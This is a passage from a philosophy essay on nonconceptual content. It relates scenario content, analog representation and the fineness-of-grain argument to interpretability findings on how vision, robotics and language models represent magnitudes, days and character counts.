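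Peacocke's recipe specifies each point separately, so it cannot express content of this sort, such as the content that there is something red at p₁ or at p₃. That content allows three combinations: red at both points, red only at p₁, and red only at p₃. To include all three, V(p₁) and V(p₃) must each allow both red and other values, but then S also includes fillings with red at neither point.

Scenario content requires each point to be specified separately. Without this requirement, any set of fillings would count as a scenario, so the caption "there is a red kettle here" would also have scenario content, and the notion would no longer distinguish perception from thought. The requirement may be too strict for people, since someone can glimpse a red thing at the edge of her vision without seeing exactly where it is. Still, a CLIP embedding is a poor candidate for scenario content as originally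 defined, unless other components use it in a way that gives it more detailed content than its training did.

### Content as what a creature can do

In *The connectionist construction of concepts* (1990), Cussins argued that classical cognitive science explains psychological phenomena by relations between concepts, and between concepts and the organs of sense and movement. He considered this kind of explanation inappropriate for connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks. He instead specified the content of experience by the creature's abilities to act on what it perceives.

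*Content, Embodiment and Objectivity* (1992), where Cussins develops a later version of the theory, illustrates this with a coffee mug. The mug, its contents and the table make up what he calls the realm of reference, which determines whether a thought about the mug is true. The perceiver's abilities to grasp the mug, follow it as it moves and notice changes in it belong to the realm of embodiment. Following an idea he finds in Evans, Cussins specifies what the mug means to the perceiver by referring to these abilities. She has them as practical knowledge of how to deal with the mug and does not have to think about them.

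Cussins uses abilities to explain what he calls cognitive significance, or how the mug figures in the perceiver's experience. He does not use them to give truth conditions, because the mug and the table determine what is true. This is his reply to the objection that his account makes truth depend on skill, when a clumsy person can be just as right that there is a mug on the table.

This reply has a problem if content consists in correctness conditions, because a list of abilities does not supply any. Cussins's account does allow for success and failure, but we cannot define a correct perceptual state as one that would lead to successful action, since someone may see exactly where a mug is and still drop it because it is wet. Ability-based content thus explains why a perception matters to a creature better than it explains when the perception is wrong.

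### Chrisley's simulated explorer

Ron Chrisley built on Cussins's ideas with a network called the Connectionist Navigational Map. Chrisley and Holland (1994), in *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology*, tested it on a simulated agent in a grid of 9 by 9 cells. The agent can move to any adjacent cell, including diagonally, and in each cell it receives a "sensation" of four binary digits. The 81 cells share only 16 possible sensations, so the agent cannot always tell where it is from what it senses.

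The network has two parts. The first, T, takes a code of five numbers for the agent's location and a code for a move, and produces a code for the next location. The second, D, turns a location code into a predicted sensation. To predict what it would sense after going north and then east from location a, the agent computes

D(T(T(a, north), east)).

It learns by replaying a remembered journey without receiving the sensations as input, while the training algorithm adjusts both parts to reduce its prediction errors. Nobody specifies which code the network should use for which cell. A code gets its meaning for the agent from the sensations it would lead the agent to expect after each possible move, which is close to Cussins's idea. This is only a first step towards his theory, because the experiment tests whether the agent predicts the results of moving, not whether it uses those predictions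 to navigate.

Chrisley found in 1993 that the network often developed equivalent codes for a cell it reached by different routes. It could then apply what it had learned about the cell on one route to the other, and so predict the results of paths it had never taken. He saw this as a step towards representing a place independently of how one got there. Holland later showed that the codes also became alike for different cells that produced the same sensation. Some of the apparent progress towards representing places may therefore have come from representing only how they seem.

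To compare two codes properly, Chrisley and Holland measured how often the network's predictions from them agreed for the current cell and the eight moves. Codes that were numerically close did not always produce similar predictions. One code was 0.87 away from a second and 0.74 away from a third, but its predictions for the surrounding cells matched the second's in 62.5 per cent of cases and the third's in only 50 per cent. Inferring what an activation represents from nearby activations can therefore be misleading.

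Chrisley also wanted to use artificial agents to describe content. *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994) argues that the usual way of reporting content, with a clause such as "that the cup is yellow", does not work for nonconceptual content, and that concepts from robotics can help specify it. In *Robotic Specification of the Non-Conceptual Content of Visual Experience* (2007), Chrisley and Parthemore explored using a robot's states to produce images that specify what an organism sees. They developed the same proposal in *Synthetic Phenomenology*.

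The robot in this proposal does not need to have experiences, because it only models an organism that has them. Similarly, a theorist could use one of VGGT's point maps to specify where surfaces appear to be in a person's visual experience. The map would be a good tool for this even if the network's activations had no content. Showing that a network's output can describe scenario content is therefore much easier than showing that the network itself has such content.

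### Models trained to act

Vision-language-action models take in images and instructions and produce robot movements. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a post on The Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that developers train recent models such as Google's Gemini Robotics on images, language, the robot's sense of its own posture and records of its movements. They hold that a state represents what learning or training selected it to carry information about. On their view, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for such representation. Connecting a language model to a robot, for example, does not by itself change what the model's states represent, but training on actions can, because it selects some states for helping the robot bring about certain results.

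These models are better candidates for Cussins's kind of content than image encoders are, but an activation that helps a robot pick up a mug might record either a movement or the mug's place. Suppose a mug is at (0.4, 0.1) metres from the robot's base. A hand that starts at (0, 0) has to move by (0.4, 0.1), but a hand that starts at (0.2, 0) has to move by (0.2, 0.1). A researcher could test this by removing the mug from view and inserting the activations from a trial in which the hand started at (0, 0). If the activations record the movement, a hand that starts at (0.2, 0) will end up at (0.6, 0.1) and miss the mug's place. If they record the place, and the model combines this with the hand's current position, the hand will reach (0.4, 0.1) from either start.

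The researcher could then record the activations with the camera turned by 30 degrees. If the same part of the activations still led the hand to the right place, that part would represent the mug's position relative to the robot's body, not just the camera. The body would then be the kind of origin that VGGT's maps lack, because the robot's movements would depend on it. This would not supply the rest of a scenario, since a robot may need to represent where the handle is but not the hue or orientation of every visible surface.

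Some ways of training such a model complicate the ability-based account. If the training algorithm only rewards the model for copying recorded movements, it selects activations for producing movements like the demonstrator's, whether or not the mug ends up in the robot's hand. The demonstrator's success may still link those activations to the mug indirectly. The link is more direct if the training also rewards the model for lifting the mug.

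The ability to grasp the mug also belongs to the robot with its arm, not to the network alone. If technicians disconnected the arm but left the sensor readings unchanged, the network would compute the same activations, but the robot could no longer grasp anything. On a theory that bases content on present abilities, the content of the activations would change. Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to selection history suggests that it would not, since disconnecting the arm does not alter what training selected the activations for. An advantage of their view is that an activation could still misrepresent where the mug is while the arm is disconnected.

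A vision-language-action model might also provide the contrast that the encoder with the two reds lacked. If one state in the model guided its grip and another combined reusable concepts to plan a task, a researcher could compare their contents. She could check, for instance, whether the model can use the width it sets for its grip to answer which of two mugs is wider. A failure would suggest that the state guiding the grip does not draw on the concepts used in answering, but it would not show whether the two states have different kinds of content.

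## Analog content and continuous activation spaces

Philosophers often call perception analog and thought digital. Activations can seem analog too, because they are lists of numbers that usually change only slightly when the input changes slightly. But "analog" has two senses, one about how specific a signal's information is and the other about how a magnitude in the vehicle varies with what it represents.

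### Two senses of "analog"

Fred Dretske defined the informational sense of "analog" in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the fact that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s, and in analog form if it does. In his example, the sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries the same fact in analog form, because it also shows how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like.

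In the case of the two reds, B's vector (0.90, 0.26) carries the information that the patch is red in analog form, because it also carries information about the shade. The classifier's output "red" carries the same information in digital form. Dretske held that conceptual thought begins with this kind of conversion, in which a system keeps the information that something is F and discards the detail.

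A signal is analog in this sense only relative to a particular fact. If B's vector carries no information about the patch beyond its exact shade, it carries in digital form the fact that the patch has that shade.

The mirroring sense of "analog" goes back to David Lewis. Nelson Goodman had tied analog representation, roughly, to continuity, and Lewis replied in 1971 that it depends instead on using physical magnitudes to represent numbers. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* illustrates this with two thermometers. In a liquid thermometer, a 74 cm column is taller than a 73 cm one, just as 74 degrees is more than 73. On a digital display, "74" is a different pattern from "73", but it is not more of anything.

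A state can be analog in either sense without being analog in the other. A display that reads "74.3" carries in analog form the fact that the temperature is above 70, because it gives a more specific temperature, but its digits do not mirror the temperature. A thermometer column that moves only in whole degrees mirrors the temperature, but a height of 74 cm carries in digital form the fact that the temperature is at least 74 and below 75, because it carries nothing more specific.

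### A thermometer that moves in steps

In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* (2026), Maley states the conditions for mirroring exactly. R is an analog representation of a quantity Q, with resolution r, if:

1. the amount of some property P of R specifies the amount of Q;
2. P is a monotonic function f of Q, and f is a homomorphism, which here means that it preserves the order of the amounts;
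3. any change in P reflects a change in Q, but a change in Q shows up in P only if it is greater than r.

Maley's example is a thermometer for temperatures from 0 to 100 °C, with a column that rises from 0 to 100 cm in steps of 1 cm, so r is 1 °C. Suppose the column moves up at each whole degree. Then 23.4 °C and 23.9 °C both give 23 cm, and 25.2 °C gives 25 cm. The column has only 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures, so the mapping f from temperature to height cannot be one-to-one. It still preserves order in the sense that if a ≤ b, then f(a) ≤ f(b), so a taller column always means a higher temperature.

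The third condition is only roughly true of this thermometer, because a rise from 23.9 to 24.1 °C moves the column even though the rise is smaller than r. A rise of a full degree, however, always moves the column.

Steps of this kind do not prevent a representation from being analog. The second hand of a watch that ticks once a second is analog, because its angle never decreases as the minute passes. Conversely, a continuous code need not be analog. Imagine a thermometer whose height in centimetres is the temperature in °C plus 50 for temperatures below 50 °C, and minus 50 for all others. The column can take any height, and each temperature has a different height. But 49 °C gives 99 cm and 51 °C gives 1 cm, so the heights do not preserve the order of the temperatures.

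Maley requires a mapping from temperatures to heights to preserve the natural order of the magnitudes, by which 5 cm is less than 12 cm. Without this requirement, we could invent an order to suit any such mapping. Maley's example sends 0 °C to 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm, which preserves order if we stipulate that 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5.

Activations that vary almost continuously are analog in the mirroring sense only if some magnitude in them rises and falls with the represented quantity. That magnitude could be the value of one unit, a weighted sum of many units, or the distance between two vectors. Since a vector of 4,096 numbers allows endlessly many weighted sums, researchers can easily find one that fits a few examples by chance.

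### Compressed number lines

Much of the research on magnitudes in language models concerns numbers and uses a test from the study of human perception. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference (ΔS) that someone can detect in a magnitude (S) is proportional to that magnitude, so ΔS/S = k. For a person with k = 0.2, 12 is just distinguishable from 10, and 120 from 100. We would expect this if the person's internal magnitudes grew with the logarithm of the number, because log 12 − log 10 equals log 120 − log 100.

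In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for such a number line in six language models. They drew numbers from groups near successive powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. They put each number x in a prompt of the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=" and recorded the activation at the last equals sign. They then reduced each activation to one number using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most.

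The table gives two of their measures for the layer where that direction captured most of the variation. The rank correlation is 1 if the activations preserve the order of the numbers perfectly. The scaling index is the factor by which the spacing grows from one power of ten to the next. It is 10 for evenly spaced numbers, 1 for logarithmic spacing, and below 1 for compression stronger than logarithmic. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with random letter strings about as long as the numbers, ranking the strings as if each letter were a digit.

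| Model | Rank correlation, numbers | Scaling index, numbers | Rank correlation, letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |

Five of the six models preserve the order of the numbers well. But Mistral and Pythia preserve the order of the letter strings almost as well, so string length may explain part of the result. The compression also depends on the method. Using the direction that best predicts the numbers instead gave scaling indices from 1.15 to 14.87.

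Maley's conditions allow any monotonic function, so the line can be logarithmic or evenly spaced. It matters more which of the two directions the rest of the model uses to determine the number, and neither method can show that.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) combined measurements of this kind with behavioural tests and interventions. Cacioli presented 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in short sentences and compared the distances between the resulting activations with the differences between the numbers' logarithms. In Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 at the layers where the pattern was clearest, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the differences between the numbers themselves. The logarithmic pattern fitted better than the linear one in all 16 later layers of both main models. It also fitted better for durations and lengths.

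The models' answers matched the pattern less well. Llama was asked which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", is larger. It was right 75 per cent of the time when the larger number exceeded the smaller by 5 per cent, and 89 per cent when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimates Llama's Weber fraction at 0.20, within the human range, although the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. Both models performed at chance on durations and lengths. The mixed units in those questions may explain this, since the models' activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not alike.

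Cacioli also shifted Llama's activations along a direction that predicts the logarithm of the number. In layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern is much clearer, the shift had only 1.2 times the effect of random ones. The shift therefore affected the comparison more in a layer with a less clear number line. But the experiment tested only one direction per layer, and 26 numbers are too few to determine that direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The later layers may also use magnitude in a way that such a shift doesn't change.

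Distances between activations also don't determine the format of the representation, as Cacioli points out. Amit Levy and Mor Geva found evidence that language models code numbers digit by digit, with a separate circle for each digit. Cacioli replies that the numbers' logarithms explain 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances, while their digit counts explain only 8 to 15 per cent. But a number's digit count doesn't determine which digits it contains, so a model could have both a number line and a code for each digit.

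### Days on a circle

Some quantities don't fit on a line. The days of the week return to Monday after Sunday, and no single magnitude could rise from each day to the next. A circle solves this problem. If Monday is day 0, a model could give day d the two numbers

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

Neither number rises steadily with d, so neither satisfies Maley's second condition. But the angle between two days' vectors on the circle grows with the number of days between them, up to half a week.

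Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then tested models on 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Mistral answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, but GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10.

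To test whether the circle affects the answer, the researchers replaced a day's position on it with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this moved the models towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire layer. When they tried positions off the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. A rotation of about 103 degrees would turn Monday into Wednesday, but the experiments do not show that the models calculate by rotating.

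Activations can also fall between the days on the circle. Mistral's activation moved towards the previous day when a prompt mentioned "very early" on a given day, and towards the next day when it mentioned "very late".

### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces in more detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a code. The task is again to break lines at a fixed width. The model has to keep track of the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

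A linear probe predicts the character count from the activations after an early layer very well (R² = 0.985), but the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve in about six dimensions rather than a straight line. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are slightly similar again. The similarity between two vectors therefore does not steadily decrease as their counts get further apart, although the counts are in order along the curve.

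The curve lets an attention mechanism, which multiplies vectors, compare two numbers. Suppose a model coded the count and the width as plain numbers. Multiplying a count of 47 by a width of 50 gives 2,350, but multiplying a count of 40 by a width of 60 gives 2,400, even though the end of the line is further away. The product therefore cannot be used to tell whether the line is nearly full.

Now suppose, to simplify the real case, that the model places every number n at an angle of 2n degrees on a circle, and that an attention head rotates the vector for the count by 6 degrees. For a count i and a width k, the product of the two vectors is

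cos(2(k − i − 3)°).

This is 1, its highest possible value, for 47 and 50, and about 0.83 for 40 and 60. The product now peaks when exactly three characters remain, whatever the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that work this way, with several covering different distances from the end of the line. When they replaced the part of the activation that codes the count with the average for a different count, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly. Removing that part greatly affected the model's predictions only where a line break came next.

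### Relations that the model uses

Matching structures are easy to find. Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), argues that such a match contributes to content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. For example, language models give similar activations to words for similar colours. But this match may be a coincidence, or the activations may mirror another structure that happens to match the colours, such as the contexts in which people use colour words.

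GPT-2's circle for the days of the week has not been shown to meet this requirement. The circle mirrors the order of the days, but the model fails at the arithmetic that would use this order. The model may use the circle for some other task, but until someone finds one, we have a match between structures and little evidence that the relations between the vectors represent relations between days. Claude's character counts are a much stronger case, because the attention heads use the relation between two positions on the curve, and the line breaks depend on that relation.

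Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, uses such differences to argue that one model can contain several formats. Some representations are nominal. A token's number in the vocabulary, for example, stands for a piece of text, but a higher number doesn't mean more of anything. Other representations have an analog format, because the system of vehicles mirrors something in the world. Mallory calls a representation structural only if the model also computes with the relations between vehicles. An attention head does this when it multiplies two vectors, but he finds no comparable operation in older recurrent networks, which compress earlier input into one vector.

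Maley holds that structural and analog representation are the same thing. On this view, a photograph differs from a thermometer only in having more dimensions, since the grey value at each point mirrors the light at the corresponding point in the scene, and the positions of the points mirror positions in the scene. Mallory accepts Maley's use of homomorphisms but denies that the two kinds of representation are the same, because one can keep adding dimensions to a vehicle without adding any operation sensitive to them.

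The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Maley only says what makes a representation analog, not what makes something a representation. Mallory's distinction is more useful for activations. An unused number line may still protect a model against noise, because a small error in the vehicle produces only a small error in what it represents. But a claim about what the relations in the vehicle represent needs evidence that something uses them.

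### From analog vehicles to nonconceptual content

A display that reads "74" and a column 74 cm high can represent the same temperature. If the column moves in whole degrees and the display drops the decimals, both are correct exactly when the temperature is at least 74 and below 75 degrees. The difference in format alone is no reason to assign them different kinds of content.

Some theories of format would make the connection closer. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo distinguish theories that classify formats by content, by vehicle, or by the function that maps one to the other. They call a recent proposal of Peacocke's content-based because it counts representations as analog if they represent magnitudes. Read literally, the proposal makes the digits "74" analog when they stand for a temperature. It also doesn't help the nonconceptualist, since people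 have beliefs about magnitudes.

Dretske's sense of "analog" doesn't imply nonconceptual content either. If a belief that a tile is scarlet carries information about the tile, it carries in analog form the information that the tile is red. But the belief that the tile is scarlet is as conceptual as the belief that it is red. B's vector differs from the classifier's output only in carrying more specific information.

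Human vision also lacks a single analog format that would separate it from thought. *Mapping the Visual Icon* (Clarke 2021) discusses the view that early vision is like a picture, where each part shows colour and shape together. In an experiment that counts against this view, people briefly saw a blue T, a green X and a red O while attending to something else, and often reported combinations such as a blue O. Vision seems to register colours and shapes separately at first and can then combine them wrongly. So vehicles can recombine without belonging to a thinker with concepts.

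### Beck's argument from analog magnitudes

In *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2012), Jacob Beck argued from analog magnitudes to nonconceptual content, using evidence from animals that discriminate quantities according to Weber's law. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a pigeon can tell that 40 pecks are fewer than 50 and that 45 are fewer than 60, but cannot tell 40 from 45 because they are too close. If the pigeon had concepts of these quantities, the generality constraint would require that it could also think that 40 pecks are fewer than 45. Beck argued that it cannot think this, and that its states therefore have nonconceptual content. He concluded that such content is found in cognition as well as in perception.

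A critic might say that the pigeon can have the thought but that noise in its nervous system prevents it from judging reliably. Similarly, people fail to understand sentences that are too long for their memory, and we don't conclude that they lack the concepts in them. Beck can reply that memory is an external limit on thoughts of every kind, whereas the limit on comparing 40 with 45 comes from how the animal represents quantities.

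One could also reply that the pigeon has nothing to recombine because it doesn't represent 40 and 45 separately. But 45 and 50 are even closer in ratio, so they should also share a representation, and then 40 and 50 would share one too. Since the pigeon can tell 40 from 50, anyone who gives this reply needs a subtler account of what the pigeon represents, such as overlapping ranges.

Susan Carey draws a different conclusion from similar evidence. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she treats representations of number in infants and animals as conceptual because of their role in inference, although she takes their format to be analog. Whether Beck or Carey is right depends partly on what counts as having a concept.

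Even if the pigeon fails the generality constraint, that failure most directly shows that it lacks certain concepts, which is a claim about its abilities. To reach a conclusion about content, Beck relies on the view that a representation's structure determines what kind of content it has. Heck holds a similar view about belief. Speaks and Byrne would want a separate argument for this link between structure and content, because the pigeon's state and a person's belief might both have the content that there were 40 pecks.

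The argument doesn't transfer easily to the language models that Cacioli tested. Llama compared expressions for close numbers less accurately, but still did much better than chance. With ordinary digits, it made the same comparison correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. So it seems able to compare any two of these numbers, even if one of its internal codes is compressed. One could restrict the claim to the compressed code, but the generality constraint applies to a thinker as a whole, and the code is only part of a thinker.

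Claude's character count is a better candidate. The attention heads can compare it with any line width in the range Gurnee and colleagues tested, but that doesn't show the count can be used for anything else. In the trials with the Jacobian lens, changing the number Claude reported did not move its line breaks, so the count that guides them may be separate from the model's general ability to think about numbers.

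A researcher could test this by copying the count from one line of text into a prompt about something else, such as a list of 20 apples. If the model's answer to "how many apples?" never changed, the count would fail to recombine outside its task. That would strengthen the case for state nonconceptualism on Schmidt's reading, but without Beck's premise about structure, it wouldn't show that the count has a different kind of content from the answer "46".

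### Concepts as regions of a space

Peter Gärdenfors turns the connection between geometry and the nonconceptual around. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he describes concepts themselves as geometric. A space has dimensions such as hue, brightness or weight, which belong to domains such as colour. An object's properties at a given moment are a point in the space, and a natural property, such as being red, is a convex region of one domain. A region C is convex if, for any points x and y in C and any t between 0 and 1,

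tx + (1 − t)y

is also in C. In other words, whatever lies between two reds is also red. A richer concept, such as *apple*, consists of regions in several domains together with information about how they are correlated.

Assigning each vector to the nearest typical example always divides a space into convex regions, if distance is Euclidean. Suppose the typical red has the vector (0.90, 0.22) and the typical orange has (0.70, 0.60). Patches A and B, at (0.90, 0.20) and (0.90, 0.26), are both nearer to the typical red, so they are classified as red, and so is every point on the line between them.

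On this account, concepts are made of analog codes. An interval on a number line is a convex region, so a pigeon that groups quantities from about 38 to 44 would have a simple numerical concept, whereas Beck says its states are nonconceptual. The two views apply different standards. A region guarantees that the creature sorts things in a certain way, but not that it can compare any two numbers.

The account is still compatible with state nonconceptualism, because a system can produce the point (0.90, 0.26) before it has marked off any region around it, and so can register a shade for which it has no concept. But the account makes content nonconceptualism harder to defend. If perception gives a point and a concept gives a region, they differ in size rather than in kind, because a point is the smallest possible region. This resembles the possible-worlds theory, on which perceiving red27 and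 believing that something is red also differ only in how much they exclude.

Gärdenfors placed the activity of neural networks on a level below concepts and did not mean that every activation space is a conceptual space. A single unit in a network rarely corresponds to a dimension like hue. Convex regions in a network are also weaker evidence of a conceptual space than they might seem. Suppose a final classifier gives each label i the score wᵢ·x + bᵢ and chooses the highest. If two vectors both score highest for "red", so does every vector between them, because each score changes at a constant rate along the line from one to the other. The region for "red" in the classifier's input space is therefore convex even if the labels are bad.

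A more informative test would use earlier layers, where the form of the classifier doesn't guarantee the result. The researcher could take the activations for two red objects, insert points between them into the network, and check whether the later layers still classify the object as red. She could test whether colour and shape form separate domains with the same kind of swaps that would test whether B's shade is reusable. If the swaps worked, the regions would meet the standard of free recombination as well as the standard of discrimination.

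## The argument from fineness of grain

Fineness of grain is how small a difference in one property a state can register. In 1982 Evans asked whether people have as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart, and he expected the answer to be no. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument from fineness of grain has been discussed more than any other argument that perception is nonconceptual.

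### Evans's argument in steps

Applied to the chips red27 and red29, the argument is:

1. A woman looking at the two chips can tell them apart, because her experience represents each as having its own shade.
2. Specifying what her experience represents requires the concepts *red27* and *red29*.
3. She has neither concept. Her only concept for both chips is *red*.
4. So she can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content.
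5. If a subject can be in a type of state without having those concepts, the content of such states differs in kind from the content of beliefs.
6. So perceptual content differs in kind from the content of beliefs.

Line 4 is state nonconceptualism about perception, and line 6 is content nonconceptualism. Evans's observation about shades supports only the first four lines. Line 5 is the extra premise that Byrne, Speaks and Crowther asked nonconceptualists to defend.

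In *Nonconceptual Content and Recognitional Capacities*, Abath distinguishes the claim that people lack concepts for the shades they see from the claim that they do not need such concepts to see them. Even if people had all these concepts, they might not need them to see the shades, so refuting premise 3 would block Evans's argument without showing that perception is conceptual.

### "That shade"

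McDowell rejects premise 3. He thinks Evans considered only general concepts, such as those we express with "chartreuse" or "lime", and overlooked demonstrative ones. In a passage Ablondi quotes in *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* (2002), McDowell says "that shade" can express a concept "exactly as fine-grained as the experience", because the sample in view determines which shade the phrase picks out. The woman can think *that shade* about one chip and *that shade* about the other, so she has two concepts. When she judges that both chips are red, she moves from a more specific conceptual content to a less specific one.

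McDowell doubts that a capacity someone could use only in the presence of a colour sample would be conceptual. He therefore requires the capacity to outlast the sample, if only briefly. In his example, someone remembers the colour of a rose and wants her walls painted that shade. She has the shade itself in mind, whereas someone who wants her walls to match "the rose I saw on Tuesday" may have forgotten what it looked like. Bill Brewer has a similar requirement.

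Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, argues that critics have underestimated this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Settegast takes McDowell to hold that thought and experience contain the same Fregean senses, but that thought presents them in language and experience presents them in sensory form. On that reading, the rich detail of experience comes from the way experience presents its content, so that detail is no reason to think experience has a different kind of content from thought.

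### Recognising a shade again

Kelly (2001) used McDowell's requirement against him in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*. Under Kelly's re-identification condition, a person has a demonstrative concept of something only if she can consistently identify it again as falling under that concept. She may make some mistakes, and the interval between identifications may be extremely short.

Kelly supports the condition with a thought experiment. An examiner shows a man a triangle on the left and a square on the right, and the man always says correctly that the shapes differ. The examiner then shows him the triangle ten times and asks each time whether it is the shape that was on the left. He says yes five times and no five times. Kelly concludes that the man has no concept he could express by pointing at the triangle and saying "that shape".

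The same could happen with two similar greens. Someone choosing paint may clearly prefer one chip, drop both, and then be unable to tell which she preferred. If so, she saw a difference between the shades but had no demonstrative concepts of them, and premise 3 stands.

Some invented numbers show how she could tell the two chips apart side by side but fail to identify one reliably from memory. Suppose the chips are 6 units apart on some scale of colour, and each look adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. When she compares the chips side by side, the combined error has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so she almost never mistakes one for the other. Now suppose she sees one chip alone and compares it with her memory of the left one. She says "left" unless it seems at least 3 units from the remembered chip in the direction of the right chip. If remembering added no error, she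 would be correct about 98 per cent of the time. If remembering the left chip for a minute adds an error with a standard deviation of 20, she will be correct only about 56 per cent of the time.

Kelly considers several replies. McDowell could deny that such people exist, but this would be a claim about how human memory happens to work, and he needs perception to be necessarily conceptual. He could also deny that the woman experiences the two shades, but that would make conceptualism true by definition.

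Kelly finds another reply harder to answer, which is that the viewer may have a single experience representing *that difference* between the chips, rather than two experiences of specific shades. This reply would undermine premise 1, but it would not apply to an encoder that processes the two reds separately, because such an encoder gives patch A a vector whether or not patch B is present.

Others have questioned the re-identification condition. Kelly admits that someone looking at a shade of red can think that it is darker than one apple and lighter than a certain wine, whether or not she could recognise it later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brewer replied in 2005 by revising the condition, and Philippe Chuard argued in 2006 that no version of it is necessary for having a demonstrative concept. Kelly, Jérôme Dokic and Elisabeth Pacherie consider it essential.

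Chuard's position seems plausible for thoughts someone has while looking. The man with the triangle cannot connect the shape he sees now with the one he saw earlier, but he may still have been able to think about the first one at the time. Someone might also remember a thought without being able to recognise what it was about. For example, a person who thought "that shade is dark" can later conclude that she saw something dark, even if she could not pick out the chip.

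*Belief, Re-identification and Fineness of Grain* (2012) argues that the case for nonconceptualism fails even if Kelly's condition is kept. Kelly concludes that experiences of this kind plausibly have nonconceptual contents. If "nonconceptual" here means different in kind from the contents of beliefs, this conclusion again requires premise 5.

### Seeing before pointing

Heck's 2000 priority argument would apply even if the woman had a demonstrative concept for every shade she saw. She can think *that shade* because she sees the shade. Her experience therefore helps explain why she has the concept, so the concept cannot be what gives the experience its content. Joseph Levine adds that someone who points before seeing does not know what she is pointing at.

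Brewer replies that the explanation need not be causal. On his view, to experience a colour sample is to entertain a content that includes the demonstrative concept of its shade, so neither the experience nor the concept comes first. This reply is consistent, but it assumes the connection between experience and concepts that Heck asks conceptualists to explain.

Heck also considers someone who hallucinates a shade that she has never seen and that doesn't occur in nature. She has no sample to fix what "that shade" refers to, but her experience still represents a specific shade. The network equivalent would be a vector that no image produces and that a researcher inserts. If the matching component had no exact sample, it would select the nearest one. That might show that the component responds to the vector, but not which shade the vector represents.

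### Heck's argument from structure

In 2007 Heck agreed that the usual argument about shades establishes at most the state view, and gave a different argument for the content view:

1. States of a certain type have conceptual content only if they satisfy the generality constraint because their bearer combines separate abilities.
2. Perceptual states do not satisfy the constraint in this way, whereas beliefs do.
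3. So perceptual states and beliefs have different kinds of content.

This argument does not depend on whether the perceiver lacks any concepts. Heck reads Evans as interested in how specific experience is. An object that looks blue always looks a particular shade of blue. Experience represents it as blue only implicitly, much as someone may see six coasters on a table without knowing how many there are until she counts. But this specificity does not by itself violate the generality constraint. Heck accepts McDowell's reply that someone who sees a shade can also wonder whether something she saw last week had it.

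Heck illustrates a different kind of content with the mental maps people use to find their way around. Nobody has a map that is the negation of their map of Boston, or one that means that either their map or their spouse's is right. Moving one landmark on a map changes its relations to many others, whereas a change of belief may affect only one claim. Heck therefore describes the content of such a map as a distribution of things in space, and thinks the content of visual experience is similar.

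Colour perception may violate the constraint. Suppose vision can represent two points as having the same colour only if they are on one small, connected surface. A person could then see x as the same colour as y, and y as the same colour as z, without seeing x as the same colour as z. Heck also imagines looking at opposite corners of a 10-by-10 grid of blue patches. Even if her experience represents both patches as the same shade, she may be unable to say whether they look the same.

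The grid is weak evidence because the viewer has to move her eyes from one corner to the other and may misremember the first patch. Heck presents the claims about vision as empirical suggestions. The argument also needs a reading of the generality constraint that beliefs satisfy and perceptions do not. Clapp and Duhau's work suggests that such a reading may be hard to find.

Another objection is that these facts concern vehicles. If the map and a long description are correct in the same situations, someone who identifies content with correctness conditions can say they have the same content in different formats. Heck replies that we explain behaviour by what states represent, and that the parts of a representation contribute to the explanation. The belief that water is H₂O and the belief that salt is NaCl have the same structure and are true in the same possible worlds, but they have different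 effects. Heck concludes that content should include how a state represents something. Toribio defends this approach for theories that use content to explain behaviour. A critic can accept the explanation and still use "content" for correctness conditions alone.

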